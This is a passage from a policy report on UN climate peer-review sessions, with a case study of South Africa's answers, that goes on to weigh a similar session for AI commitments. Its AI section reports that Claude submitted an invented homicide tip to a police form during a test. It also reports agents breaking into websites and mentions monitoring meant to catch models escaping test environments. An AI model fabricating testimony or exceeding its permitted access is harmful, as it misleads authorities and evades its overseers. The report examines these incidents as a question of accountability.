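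It is hard to know whether a tougher session would drive countries away. The Universal Periodic Review lets governments make recommendations to each other, and it covers every UN member. But it examines states partly against human rights treaties they have ratified, which are a firmer standard than a pledge each country writes for itself.

#### India's objection

India feared that transparency rules would shape the pledges. Van Deursen and Gupta quote a 2016 submission in which India warned against "the creation of a top-down regime for the establishment of subsequent NDCs".

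This could happen quietly through the reporting rules, which ask each country for a reference point, such as a base year, for measuring its progress. That suits a target to cut total emissions below their level in a past year, which is the type developed countries have. A poor country with very low emissions in that year would have little to cut, so many developing countries chose other types, such as lower emissions per unit of economic output. If the reporting tables are built around the developed-country type, governments may feel pressure to adopt it. Van Deursen and Gupta suggest this effect is likely but have not measured it.

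Questions could add to the pressure. Developing countries that lack the capacity are allowed to leave emission projections out of their reports, but New Zealand and the EU both asked China about its missing projections at FMCP3. One polite question does little to weaken that exemption, though repeating it every two years, with a recommendation on file, might do more.

Much of the dispute is about which countries should face the hard questions. India accepted scrutiny in principle. In a later submission, it called the transparency framework a foundation of the Paris Agreement and said that a fair one could "trigger ever more ambitious actions". But it wanted separate guidelines, with stricter checks on developed countries. It also wanted reports to give confidence that countries were carrying out their NDCs "fairly, adequately and at the desired pace", which is a tougher test than the FMCP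 applies to any country.

### What outsiders would have asked

Observers could not ask questions in the MA either. During the UN climate conference in December 2019, the Climate Action Network, an international coalition of environmental groups, printed its own questions in its newsletter, ECO. *Multilateral Assessment* (2019) has questions for Belgium and Bulgaria, and *Multilateral Assessment, Part II* has more for Luxembourg, New Zealand, Portugal and Switzerland. The last column of the table is a judgment about how each question would fare under the FMCP's rules.

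| Country | What ECO asked | In scope for the FMCP? |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | How far do your planned measures match your goal of a 35 percent cut by 2030? | Yes, as part of the EU's joint target |
| Bulgaria | Do you plan to stay dependent on coal? How does a proposed rise in emissions to 2030 fit with EU and UN targets? | Coal policy yes, the level of the goal doubtful |
| Luxembourg | How much will free public transport reduce car use and emissions? | Yes |
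| New Zealand | How will you get from a projected cut of 6.4 percent to the 30 percent you promised? | Yes |
| Portugal | How can you stop extracting fossil fuels if you have not cancelled gas exploration contracts? | Doubtful |
| Switzerland | What will you do about new cars, whose emissions are the highest in Europe, and about flights? | Cars yes, international flights doubtful |

None of these questions is about how a country compiles its emissions data, unlike most of the written questions that governments sent China for FMCP3.

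The question to New Zealand was probably the best. ECO took the 6.4 percent from New Zealand's biennial report, which projected emissions in 2030 under existing policies. Both percentages were cuts from 2005 levels. A useful answer would have included how much of the difference new policies would cover and how much would come from forests or foreign carbon credits. Any delegation could have used the report to ask the same question, although the MA's rules only covered targets for 2020, a limit the FMCP has removed.

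ECO was also friendly. It congratulated the governments on taking part, and a transport official from another country might have asked its question to Luxembourg. Unlike governments, though, campaigners don't need Bulgaria's help in the next negotiation. Campbell-Durufle expects developing countries in particular to hold back, because a hard question could damage diplomatic ties or even put climate finance at risk. He hopes bolder governments will ask hard questions first, perhaps about their own progress.

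### Six proposals

C2ES has suggested ways to make the FMCP more prominent and its questions franker. *Reforming the UNFCCC Sessions to Improve Negotiations and Support Implementation* (Ruchti-Crowley and Watkinson, 2026), published with ecbi, a group that supports climate negotiators, recommends more learning between governments rather than more pressure. Ruchti-Crowley worked on climate at the Swiss foreign ministry, and Watkinson was France's chief climate negotiator. They fear that the transparency system will become a "box-ticking" exercise, which is close to the critics' worry about ritual.

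| Proposal | Who has backed it | Possible under the present rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions | South Africa, which asked for more dialogue | In the meeting, if the chair allows it |
| Recorded recommendations | South Africa | No |
| Questions from observers | Some Parties, while negotiating the rules | No, but a Party can ask on their behalf |
| Sessions apart from the negotiations | Ruchti-Crowley and Watkinson | No, they must take place during an SBI meeting |
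| Higher-level speakers | C2ES | Yes |
| Links to finance and cooperation | C2ES | Largely |

Countries would find it hard to agree on new rules. In June 2026, India told the SBI's opening meeting that nobody should add "new issues and obligations beyond agreed mandates", according to Down To Earth's *At Bonn climate conference 2026 India draws a line* (2026). India was speaking about the climate talks in general, but it would probably oppose recommendations to individual countries on the same grounds.

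#### Follow-up questions

Delegates could deal with vague answers more easily if they were allowed one follow-up to each question. The main drawback is the extra time. Countries answered 106 questions in the room at FMCP3, and a two-minute follow-up to each would have added about three and a half hours to a 12-hour session. The chair could limit follow-ups to cases where the delegate says the answer missed the point, though that might feel more confrontational.

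Some answers arrive in writing after the meeting, too late for spoken follow-ups, as Japan's one-sentence reply about its 50 percent goal did. A short second round of questions on the portal would let governments follow up on these answers, though it would mean more work for the officials who reply. It would also go further than the Universal Periodic Review, which does not allow follow-up questions.

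C2ES suggests dividing the informal dialogues by theme, such as emission cuts, adaptation and support, so that the right specialists meet. That would provide some of the dialogue South Africa missed, though still not in public.

#### Recorded recommendations

A list of recommendations would give governments something to check at a country's next session. The human rights review shows that this is feasible, but also that sessions can still become a ritual. *Performing accountability* cites research finding that many delegations praise the country under review and ask nothing meaningful. One scholar of the review still values it because states use it to renew their commitments.

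Climate recommendations would also lack a shared measure of effort. Governments have not even agreed on a base year for measuring cuts. Japan, for instance, has moved its own from 1990 to 2005 and then to 2013. Gupta and colleagues want common parameters for the targets of the largest historical emitters, mostly developed countries, so that others can compare them. Van Deursen and Gupta likewise conclude that transparency achieves most when targets are precise and mandatory. If they are right, the format of the session matters less than the pledges it examines, but the pledges are also far harder to renegotiate.

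Without an agreed standard, each government would recommend whatever it preferred, and India would have fairly good reason to fear outside pressure on its targets. A milder version would let the country being questioned record what it intends to do before its next report. Some countries would choose easy tasks, but other governments could at least ask two years later whether they had done them.

#### Questions from observers

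Observers would probably ask more about gaps between promises and policies, as ECO did. They would also compete for time in a meeting that is already too short, and large organisations from rich countries might ask most of the questions. Governments agreed to be questioned by each other, not by campaigners.

A sympathetic delegation can get round the ban by asking a campaigner's question as its own. C2ES also wants each government to meet its own country's civil society groups at every annual conference and hear their views on its report. This would let Bulgarian groups question Bulgarian officials without changing the FMCP, but a government that dislikes criticism could skip the meeting.

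Ruchti-Crowley and Watkinson want outside groups to be active partners in technical discussions. At present these groups often speak briefly at the end of a meeting, when many delegates may have left. Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen's *Options for Strengthening Accountability Mechanisms in Global Environmental Governance* lists improving a treaty's facilitative process and applying pressure from outside the treaty as separate options. Campaigners can apply outside pressure without a seat in the session, provided the answers are public and clear enough to use.

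#### Sessions apart from the negotiations

Ruchti-Crowley and Watkinson would move the FMCP out of the twice-yearly meetings to relieve the timetable, which they say had 149 agenda items and sub-items at the Belém conference. They also want to make it easier for experts to attend, especially the officials who run domestic policy, because these officials know more about practical problems than negotiators do. A separate session could also give each country more time, and it would address South Africa's complaint about clashes with the political talks.

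But a separate trip costs money, and a small delegation that cannot cover two rooms at one conference may not be able to send anyone to a second. The sessions might also lose what little political attention they get. C2ES would instead keep the FMCP at the annual conference, with more time and a slot chosen for maximum attendance, and has suggested devoting days to particular regions to attract the press.

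The choice depends on whether the sessions are meant to help specialists learn from each other, which would work better at a quiet meeting of their own, or to create public pressure, which requires having ministers and journalists nearby.

#### Higher-level speakers

Ministers could say more about future plans than officials do. Before FMCP3, C2ES urged Australia, Azerbaijan, Brazil and Türkiye, which had held or were about to take leading roles at the annual conferences, to agree to send senior figures. According to the UNFCCC summary, Australia and Brazil sent prominent figures, but Azerbaijan sent a representative of its foreign ministry and Türkiye sent one from its environment ministry.

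Ministers might make the sessions more prominent without making the questions more searching. Ruchti-Crowley and Watkinson complain that ministers at climate conferences spend much of their time on prepared statements, and the FMCP begins with one. Delegates may also be more reluctant to press a minister than a fellow official. Ruchti-Crowley and Watkinson propose that each delegation appoint a "Head of Implementation", equal in rank to its chief negotiator. This person might suit the FMCP better than a minister, since they would know the policies and have some authority over them.

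#### Links to finance and cooperation

Many developing countries have conditional targets, which they promise to meet only if they receive support. C2ES suggests using the FMCP to find out whether those conditions have been met. A donor could say what it has provided and plans to provide, the recipient could say what arrived, and other governments could ask about any difference. This would make the session tougher on rich countries and give developing countries a stronger reason to ask questions. Finance is already in scope, so governments could start at the next session.

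If governments present the FMCP as a route to finance and none follows, the disappointment could damage the trust the session is supposed to build. Gupta and colleagues note that the least developed countries have described a wide range of needs in their reports, yet the money they receive remains inadequate.

C2ES also wants countries to use the session to present their work in international coalitions, such as the Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance, and to turn the obstacles they describe into investment opportunities. Ruchti-Crowley and Watkinson propose a separate platform where governments and development banks would work on problems such as debt and high borrowing costs. A country might gain more from meeting a lender than from answering another question about its inventory. But presentations about coalitions could easily turn into advertising and take up time delegates need for questions.

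## What does questioning add to a written report?

South Africa answered 19 written questions for FMCP2, in Belém in November 2025. About half of its answers added something its report had left out, but only about four gave other governments important information about its climate policy.

### Five possible additions

Questioning could add five things to a country's report and its expert review:

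- information that the report left out, such as why a programme's results have declined
- an explanation on the record from a named official, which others can refer to later
- a signal of what other governments care about
- learning between officials who do similar jobs
- public attention for a report that few people would otherwise open.

The drawbacks are the hours that officials spend on questions and answers and the time the meeting takes from a crowded negotiating schedule. The published documents show fairly directly whether a country gave new information, but the other benefits are harder to observe.

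### What South Africa's answers contained

*South Africa's First Biennial Transparency Report* (Naidoo, Thambiran and colleagues, 2024) covers the country's emissions up to 2022 and its progress towards its NDC. South Africa promised to keep emissions between 350 and 420 million tonnes in 2030, not counting natural disturbances such as wildfires. Its 2022 figure, 394.3 million tonnes, was already within that range.

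Seven experts spent five days in Pretoria in May 2025 checking South Africa's first biennial transparency report. In the UNFCCC's *Report on the technical expert review of the first biennial transparency report* (2025), they concluded that the country was making progress towards its target. A UNFCCC addendum lists 35 points on which South Africa could improve its reporting. Both documents were published on 15 August, so other governments had almost four weeks to use them before the deadline for questions.

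Canada sent seven questions, the EU five, Japan three, South Korea two, and New Zealand and the United Kingdom one each. The table sorts the answers in the UNFCCC compilation by what they add to South Africa's report. An answer counts as new if it gives at least one relevant fact, plan or admission that the report lacks, and as clarifying if it explains or expands on something in the report. A fact that appears in two answers counts only once.

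| Compared with the report | Answers | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats it | 3 | Woodland restoration; obstacles to better reporting; assumptions behind projections |
| Clarifies it | 6 | Costs of policies; wildfire data; two conflicting emission totals; how the inventory reflects new policies; archiving; quality checks |
| Adds something new | 10 | Energy-saving tax incentive; Presidential Climate Commission; liming of soils; livestock data; power company's energy-saving programme; climate information system; sector targets and carbon budgets; land and forest sink; use of AI in the inventory; energy transition plan |

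One of the ten new answers, on liming, gave information that the expert reviewers had already obtained. The other nine gave information that was in neither the report nor the review.

Japan's question about Eskom, South Africa's state power company, produced one of the most useful answers. Japan had noticed that emission savings from Eskom's energy-saving programme were falling, although the report listed the programme as "Implemented". South Africa replied that the rollout had stopped at the end of 2018 and that the redesigned programme left out households. It added that the savings reported for 2019 to 2022 were based on the assumption that equipment installed earlier was still saving as much as in 2018.

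However, a halt at the end of 2018 cannot explain most of the decline. According to the report, annual savings had already fallen from 1.83 million tonnes in 2013 to 0.13 million in 2018. Japan could have asked about this in a follow-up.

New Zealand asked how South Africa would maintain the amount of carbon its land and forests absorb. South Africa described a long list of programmes, then said it had put its national land-based programme on hold for lack of money. Under the target's rules, this absorption took 84 million tonnes off South Africa's 2022 total. Without it, the total would have been 478 million tonnes, well above the target range for 2030.

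Two other answers were useful for judging policy. When the EU asked whether the tax incentive for saving energy had drawbacks, South Africa acknowledged that some companies were claiming it for improvements they would have made anyway. It added that the incentive, due to end before 2026, might continue for another five years. South Africa told Japan how it would set emission targets for sectors and carbon budgets for companies, and that companies would have to report their progress every year.

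Some of the other new facts were minor. For example, Canada asked whether South Africa had used artificial intelligence to improve its inventory, and South Africa said no. A stricter count could leave out this answer, the one about draft regulations for the Presidential Climate Commission, and the one that referred Canada to newer quarterly reports on the energy transition plan. That would leave seven new answers out of 19.

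Questions can also clarify figures that appear to conflict. Canada asked South Africa why one document gave its net emissions for 2022 as 394.3 million tonnes and another gave 432.5 million. South Africa explained that only the higher figure included natural disturbances. This accounts for most of the difference but does not fully reconcile the figures. Naidoo and colleagues put disturbances at 40.9 million tonnes, which would make the higher figure about 435.1 million. The remaining discrepancy of 2.6 million tonnes may come from a later revision of the inventory, but South Africa did not mention one.

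The least helpful reply was about projections. Canada asked whether South Africa's 2028 report could include the policy assumptions behind its emission projections. South Africa said the assumptions were in section 2.6.1 of its current report. That section describes the projection model in general terms but lists policy assumptions among the things South Africa was not reporting. South Africa also cited the flexibility that developing countries have. The expert reviewers had already pointed out that this flexibility allows a country to use a simpler method but not to omit the description of it.

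### How far one case goes

South Africa is only one case, and it had its own reasons to answer fully. It has long supported the transparency rules, and it had a new climate law to explain. A government with more to hide might have answered more questions by repeating its report.

Sorting the answers also involves judgment, and another reader might put several of them in different categories. The comparison covers the report's passages on emissions data and climate policy, but not its finance chapter, its annexes or the separate inventory document, so a few of the "new" facts may appear in those.

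Questioning can also add information that was missing from the report but already public. The quarterly reports on the energy transition plan, for example, were already online, where a determined reader could have found them. Some of the other facts might have appeared in South Africa's second report, due at the end of December 2026. If so, the questions brought them out about 14 months earlier.

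### The other four additions

The written answers carry only the country's name, while the meeting provides explanations from named officials. UNFCCC's *Report of the Subsidiary Body for Implementation on its sixty-third session* (2026) records that Maesela Kekana gave South Africa's opening statement and Sandra Motshwanedi gave its recorded presentation. Both work for the country's environment department.

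But the report also lists both people among its nearly 40 contributors. Motshwanedi managed the project, helped answer the expert reviewers' questions and, according to the UNFCCC record of the 2020 FSV workshop, represented South Africa there too. Officials who expect to return have some reason to be careful about what they promise. That reason is stronger if other governments remember the earlier answers, but none of the 19 questions in 2025 referred to anything South Africa had said in 2020.

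The written questions suggest that other governments care mostly about data, since 12 of the 19 were about data, methods or reporting systems. At least six covered subjects that the expert reviewers had already raised, so South Africa learned little about its priorities from those. No question mentioned coal by name, although it supplied 71 percent of the country's primary energy in 2021 and Canada asked about the plan for moving away from it. South Africa was already within its emissions range for 2030, but nobody asked in writing whether it would aim for lower emissions.

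South Africa also used its answers to say what finance it wanted. It told New Zealand that it needed grants to protect its forests and other land. When Canada asked for an update on the energy transition plan, South Africa listed terms it wanted from lenders, such as better rates than it could get on the market.

The evidence that officials learned from each other is mixed. South Africa gave Canada a practical description of its inventory review, from internal checks to public comment, which another inventory team could copy. The EU asked for lessons from woodland restoration and got a list of benefits, with nothing about what had gone wrong or what South Africa would do differently. South Africa said it had not used AI and asked what Canada had learned from using it. Canada had no way to reply in the written process, although the two countries' officials could have talked in Belém.

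Public attention is probably the weakest of the five, because the FMCP has received so little of it. The written answers were ready in mid-October, a month before the meeting, and a journalist could have written a story about the Eskom reply, but publishing answers doesn't guarantee that anyone will cover them.

### What the live meeting adds

All the information in the table came from the written exchange, where questions can cite a page or a figure and the country has time to consult the people who know the answers.

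The live meeting brought in more governments. Of the 21 Parties that asked questions aloud at FMCP2, 15 had not submitted any in writing. These 15 included Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia, which are unlikely to share all the concerns of Canada or the EU. Live questioning probably also shifted the subject towards policy, judging by the oral questions left over from FMCP3.

It is harder to tell whether the meeting produced better answers. Canada had sent South Africa more written questions than anyone else but asked none aloud at FMCP2, so it did not press South Africa there on its projections or on the missing 2.6 million tonnes.

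The UNFCCC summary omits the topics of the oral questions, so readers have to watch the recordings to learn them. The record of South Africa's 2020 workshop included a summary of the proceedings. Of the nine countries, only Côte d'Ivoire has written follow-up answers on the UNFCCC page for FMCP2.

The meeting might improve the written answers, because an official who will soon face other delegates in public has a reason to reply properly and on time. This is plausible, but testing it would require a comparable written exchange with no meeting afterwards.

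#### What it costs

No one has published figures for the staff time involved. If each of South Africa's 19 answers took half a day to draft and approve, together they would have taken one official almost two working weeks. Some must have taken longer, because they drew on information from several departments or from Eskom. The governments that asked questions also had to read a long report before they could write good ones.

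If one delegate from each of the 46 Parties at FMCP2 stayed for the whole four and a half hours, they spent 207 hours there in total, or just under four hours for each of the 54 questions asked aloud. That is a small amount of time compared with the work of producing nine national reports.

The written exchange seems to produce more information for the effort. The better reasons for holding the meeting are that a wider range of governments ask questions and that officials have to answer in public.

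### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

Governments also question each other's reports under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty negotiated after the Chernobyl disaster and in force since 1996. Its parties report on the safety of their civilian nuclear power plants and meet about every three years. Before each meeting, they read each other's reports and send written questions. At the meeting, they discuss the reports in small "country groups".

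Questioning matters more in nuclear safety reviews than in the climate process, where expert reviewers do most of the checking first and leave governments less to find. Nuclear safety reports get no separate expert review beforehand, so the other governments, often represented by their nuclear regulators, do the checking themselves. A country group can also record challenges for a country to report on at the next meeting.

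The nuclear discussions are also confidential. A regulator may be more willing to describe a problem at a power plant when the press is not listening, which could help officials learn from each other. But confidential discussions lose most of the public attention an open session can attract. The FMCP adds informal dialogues to its public meeting to try to get both benefits.

In 2010, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, ran a survey about the convention. The survey included a question on how effective different parts of the review meetings were for sharing best practices.

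| Part of the meeting | Very effective | Somewhat effective | Neither, or ineffective | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer sessions | 21 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Presentations of national reports in country groups | 17 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| Other presentations | 6 | 13 | 9 | 4 |

Thirty of the 32 respondents to GAO's survey rated the question sessions very or somewhat effective, and the same number said this of the presentations of national reports. The question sessions got four more "very effective" ratings than the presentations. GAO did not ask how much either added to reading the reports.

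The counts do not show who the 32 respondents were, how GAO chose them or how many others did not reply. People who value the meetings may have been more likely to respond. The survey also measured opinions about sharing good practice, not whether any nuclear plant became safer.

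## What would a similar session add for AI commitments?

Companies write most of the public reports on AI safety, and none of the main international schemes makes a government answer other governments' questions about those reports. A session like the FMCP would probably bring out more new information about AI than the FMCP does about climate, because no expert team checks most of the AI reports first. But governments would need to make a pledge that others could ask about, and the timetable would have to be much faster.

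Most of this section is inference from the climate sessions. The evidence about AI comes from existing reporting schemes and several incidents in 2026, and it doesn't include a trial of such a session.

### Who reports on AI, and who may ask

The closest equivalent to a BTR is the voluntary report that organisations submit under the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 group of large economies started in 2023. The process produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and the G7 then asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, to set up reporting on it. OECD's *Inside AI risk management* counts 25 reports published in 2025 and 31 submitted between June and September 2026, after the OECD simplified the form. The reports cover seven themes, including incident management. Several questions now combine a tick-box with a written answer, so readers can count how many organisations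 report a practice and see how they apply it.

According to OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check only that an organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links. They don't assess whether the answers are true. The OECD may ask for more information, and it can remove an organisation from its public list for failing to respond or for acting inconsistently with its report. The FMCP has no penalty of this kind, but because OECD staff don't verify the answers, someone else would have to notice the inconsistency.

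Meltzer, Mir Teijeiro and colleagues (Brookings Institution, 2026) found that companies benefited internally and externally from documenting their practices in the first round. The global observatory at UDLAP, a Mexican university, considers the framework's flexibility one of its greatest strengths but says it can also be a limitation. Organisations describe their practices in narrative form, which makes them hard to compare.

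The other arrangements are less like a peer question session. Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the May 2024 Seoul summit, an initial 16 companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would handle severe risks, but the commitments created no body to question the companies. In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission, which can demand information and impose fines. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, an article by two outside contributors, notes that the Hiroshima framework, unlike the EU rules, is both voluntary and public.

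In 2024, national AI institutes formed an international network that is known mainly for joint testing of models. The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025 as a place for governments and others to share practices.

| Arrangement | Who reports | Who may question the report |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima framework | Companies and other organisations, voluntarily | OECD staff |
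| Seoul commitments | Companies, by publishing frameworks | Nobody with a formal role |
| EU rules | Companies, mostly in confidence | The European Commission |
| Network of AI institutes | No regular reports on pledges | Members, informally |
| UN Global Dialogue | No regular reports on pledges | Speakers can raise points, with no duty on anyone to answer |

The Commission has by far the strongest power to get answers, but it asks as a regulator, and the public sees little of the exchange.

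*International Governance of Civilian AI*, a 2023 paper by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes that an international organisation certify whether each country's oversight of AI meets common standards. Other countries could then restrict trade with those that fail. A peer question session would be far weaker but much easier to start, because it needs no agreed standard for passing or failing.

### What questions could add

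A similar session would help AI most by bringing out new information. Questions brought out new facts from South Africa even after an expert review. The Hiroshima reports go through no such review, so governments would be the first outsiders with a formal chance to ask about them. The nuclear safety convention suggests that questions matter more when other governments do most of the checking, as they do under that convention and would for AI. This is still an inference, and a company can decline to answer just as a government can.

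An explanation from a named official would also be useful, because parliamentarians, journalists and courts could refer to it later. Companies already attest that their Hiroshima reports are accurate, but governments don't have to explain in public what they do when a report turns out to be wrong.

Questions would probably be a clearer signal of concern about AI than they are about climate. Most countries use AI models built by companies elsewhere, and their governments have few formal ways to raise concerns with those companies' home governments. According to a press report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), agents built by OpenAI broke into websites, including some run by the Australian government. Australia would have a direct reason to ask the United States about that, whereas a climate delegate can rarely trace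 a particular harm to a particular country's emissions.

A session would add less by helping officials learn from each other, because they already have places to do that. The institutes' network brings testers together. The OECD publishes comparisons of the Hiroshima reports, and its *Governing agentic AI* covers how organisations manage AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves). A session could still help officials who write rules on incidents and have no obvious counterpart in a testing institute.

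AI incidents also attract attention without a session. Several large news organisations covered the chatbot's false tip to the police within days, whereas few people follow the FMCP. A session might still draw some of that attention towards what governments do afterwards, which is less exciting than the incident itself.

### A worked example: the false tip

Suppose a government that hosts a large AI developer reports that companies in its country promptly detect and disclose serious incidents. This claim is hypothetical, but it could be tested against an incident that actually happened.

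In July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page, about an unsolved murder, had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. Claude's instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not using forms in general. Claude wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched "the description", although the page contained no description.

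The website marked the tip as spam and nobody forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police learned about it only when Anthropic told them.

Claude sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, according to Bot Mutiny, which cites TechCrunch. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, but Anthropic's note gives 8 October. Anthropic published its report on 9 October. The company therefore took 72 days to find the incident and nine or ten more to tell the police.

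Other governments could use this case to ask the host government four questions, each harder than the last.

| Question | What the public accounts already answer |
|---|---|
| What counts as a serious incident, and does "promptly" run from the event or from its discovery? | Nothing on the government's definition. Anthropic judged that its cases had minimal impact |
| For each incident in the past year, how many days passed before the company found it, and how many more before it told those affected? | One case: 72 days, then nine |
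| Why did nobody notice a message to a police website for 72 days, and would your government have known if the company had said nothing? | Anthropic explained why the model sent it. Fortune and Bot Mutiny give no reason for the slow detection |
| Who outside the company has tested whether its new monitoring catches incidents it was not designed around? | Anthropic said its tools blocked all the cases it described when it tested them |

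The government's claim depends on the answer to the first question, because Anthropic reported the incident nine days after discovering it but 81 days after it happened. The government could fairly call nine days prompt. It could also say that a tip in a spam folder was not a serious incident, so the pledge did not cover it. The police would probably disagree, since they told the BBC that finding no breach of their systems did not diminish the seriousness of an AI presenting invented information as a person's knowledge of a murder.

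The second question would show whether this case was unusual. Other cases suggest it might not be. Google's Gemini model guessed its way into three companies' websites during a test in May, and Google did not disclose this until the Wall Street Journal approached it, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a Verge report. A host government may not have a full list of such delays, and it would be useful for it to admit that in public.

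The third question is about the government's own role. Anthropic said it had briefed the White House about the cases involving American government agencies and had notified each agency. It did not name them, citing security and the agencies' own requests. So the host government knew things other governments didn't, and it could say whether it had relied entirely on the company to find the cases.

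The fourth question concerns the remedy, and a good delegate would prepare for it by reading what the company has published. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automated check that blocks a model when it tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. But the model that wrote to the police had permission to visit web pages, so that check might not have caught it. Anthropic later built tools that stopped all the cases in its October report, but this doesn't show how well the tools will handle new cases. Anthropic also turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

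Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's AI testing centre who now works at the research lab Transluce, welcomed Anthropic's voluntary disclosure but said it showed the need for credible third-party verification. A session could establish whether anyone had done that verification, but could not do it itself.

Judging by the climate sessions, governments would mostly ask the first two kinds of question. The first two questions here would still be worth asking, because the host government's answers would settle what its pledge means.

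### Four objections

#### Companies hold the facts

A climate ministry usually controls its country's emissions inventory, but the facts about an AI incident are mostly on a company's servers, so an official might simply read out a statement from the company. The Philadelphia case is evidence of this weakness, because a public authority found out only when Anthropic told it.

Climate officials also depend on others for facts. South Africa needed information from its state power company to explain why its energy-saving programme had stalled. Officials who expect to be questioned have a reason to ask for such information. To get it from a private company, they may also need legal powers. The European Commission has these powers, and other governments could at least say whether they do.

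#### Secrecy and rivalry limit answers

Direct evidence supports this objection. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), says that Anthropic could remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers.

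METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material, and whether METR's findings depended on that material. Governments could adopt the same rule, so that a delegate who got an incomplete answer would at least know it was incomplete. The arrangement worked between a company and an evaluator it had agreed to admit, but the United States and China would find it much harder to agree on what each may withhold from the other.

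Some useful answers reveal no secrets. For example, knowing how many days a company takes to tell the police about a false tip would not help a rival train a model.

#### Few governments can ask expert questions

A few delegations already write most of the FMCP's questions. AI expertise is scarcer in governments than climate expertise, so even fewer delegations could end up writing most of the questions in an AI session. Countries with an AI institute would have an advantage, and many countries don't have one.

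The Philadelphia police identified the main failing in Anthropic's case without special knowledge of AI. They called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Any government could ask about delays, notification and compensation, and a small one could put the same question to every host country, as Malawi did with climate donors at FMCP3. But most delegations would need help with questions about whether a monitoring tool works.

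#### There is no agreed measure or pledge

The most serious objection to a similar session for AI is that governments would have much less to ask each other about. Each Party to the Paris Agreement has written its own NDC, often with a number in it, but the Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments are mainly promises by companies.

Shared definitions do exist. OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident and lets countries tailor their responses to their own laws. *Bridging frameworks*, from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, compares the Hiroshima questions with the EU rules. It reports that 80 percent of the questions touch on EU requirements, and that 58 percent of those, or a little under half of all the questions, align strongly or partly. The OECD also has an index of countries' progress on its Recommendation on AI, a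 commitment by governments.

None of these sets a threshold for what is good enough, but neither do the climate sessions. A government could start with a small procedural pledge, such as requiring companies to tell an affected public body within ten days of discovering an incident. Other governments could then ask whether it had kept the pledge. They would have almost nothing specific to ask about a vague promise to "promote safe AI".

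The United States might also refuse to take part. It wanted scrutiny of China at Copenhagen, but in AI it would have to answer many questions itself, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are based there. Without the United States, a session could easily spend most of its time on governments that oversee few leading developers.

### How quickly a report goes out of date

A two-year reporting cycle is slow for climate policy and would be much too slow for AI. The METR study *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that models' time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

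If that rate held, horizons would grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) over *t* months:

| Period | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months: FMCP portal opens to meeting | 0.8 | 1.8 times |
| 6 months: roughly one SBI meeting to the next | 1.7 | 3.2 times |
| 12 months: one Hiroshima reporting cycle | 3.3 | 10 times |
| 24 months: one BTR cycle | 6.7 | 100 times |

South Africa's first BTR was more than ten months old when delegates discussed it in Belém. If a report on AI were discussed after the same delay, newer models would be able to handle tasks about seven times as long as the models it described could. In the 81 days between Claude's false tip and the call to the police, the length of tasks that models can handle would grow by about two-thirds.

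A hundredfold increase in time horizon does not mean a hundredfold increase in ability or danger. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for the systems than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than ten percent in every variation. The horizons were less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong. Changing the 3.6-month doubling time by ten percent either way would put two years' growth between about 70-fold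 and 170-fold.

Tests may also overstate what models do at work. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons are much shorter in data from inside OpenAI and Google than in extrapolations from benchmarks. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations predicted.

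The case for a faster timetable holds even if horizons grow more slowly than estimated. If the doubling time were twice as long, they would still grow tenfold in two years. A report could be out of date by the time anyone asked about it, especially where it describes test results, safeguards or what agents may do without approval.

Other parts would last longer. A law that requires companies to report incidents within ten days does not go out of date when a new model comes out, although its definition of an incident might. Governments could therefore report on their laws once a year and update figures on incidents and tests every three months. That would mean four rounds of paperwork a year, and many small governments struggle to file a climate report every two years. The quarterly part would have to be short, and perhaps required only of countries that host large developers.

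### Design choices and their costs

The climate sessions suggest that an AI session would need several features from the start, since governments have found it hard to add them to the FMCP later. The AI schemes and incidents of 2026 separately support some of these features.

| Feature | Evidence about AI | Inference from climate or nuclear sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Company witnesses | Anthropic found the false tip and had to tell the police | Officials give fuller answers when they can look up the facts |
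| Follow-up questions | Anthropic's tests of its new tools leave an obvious next question | Vague answers at FMCP3 stood unchallenged |
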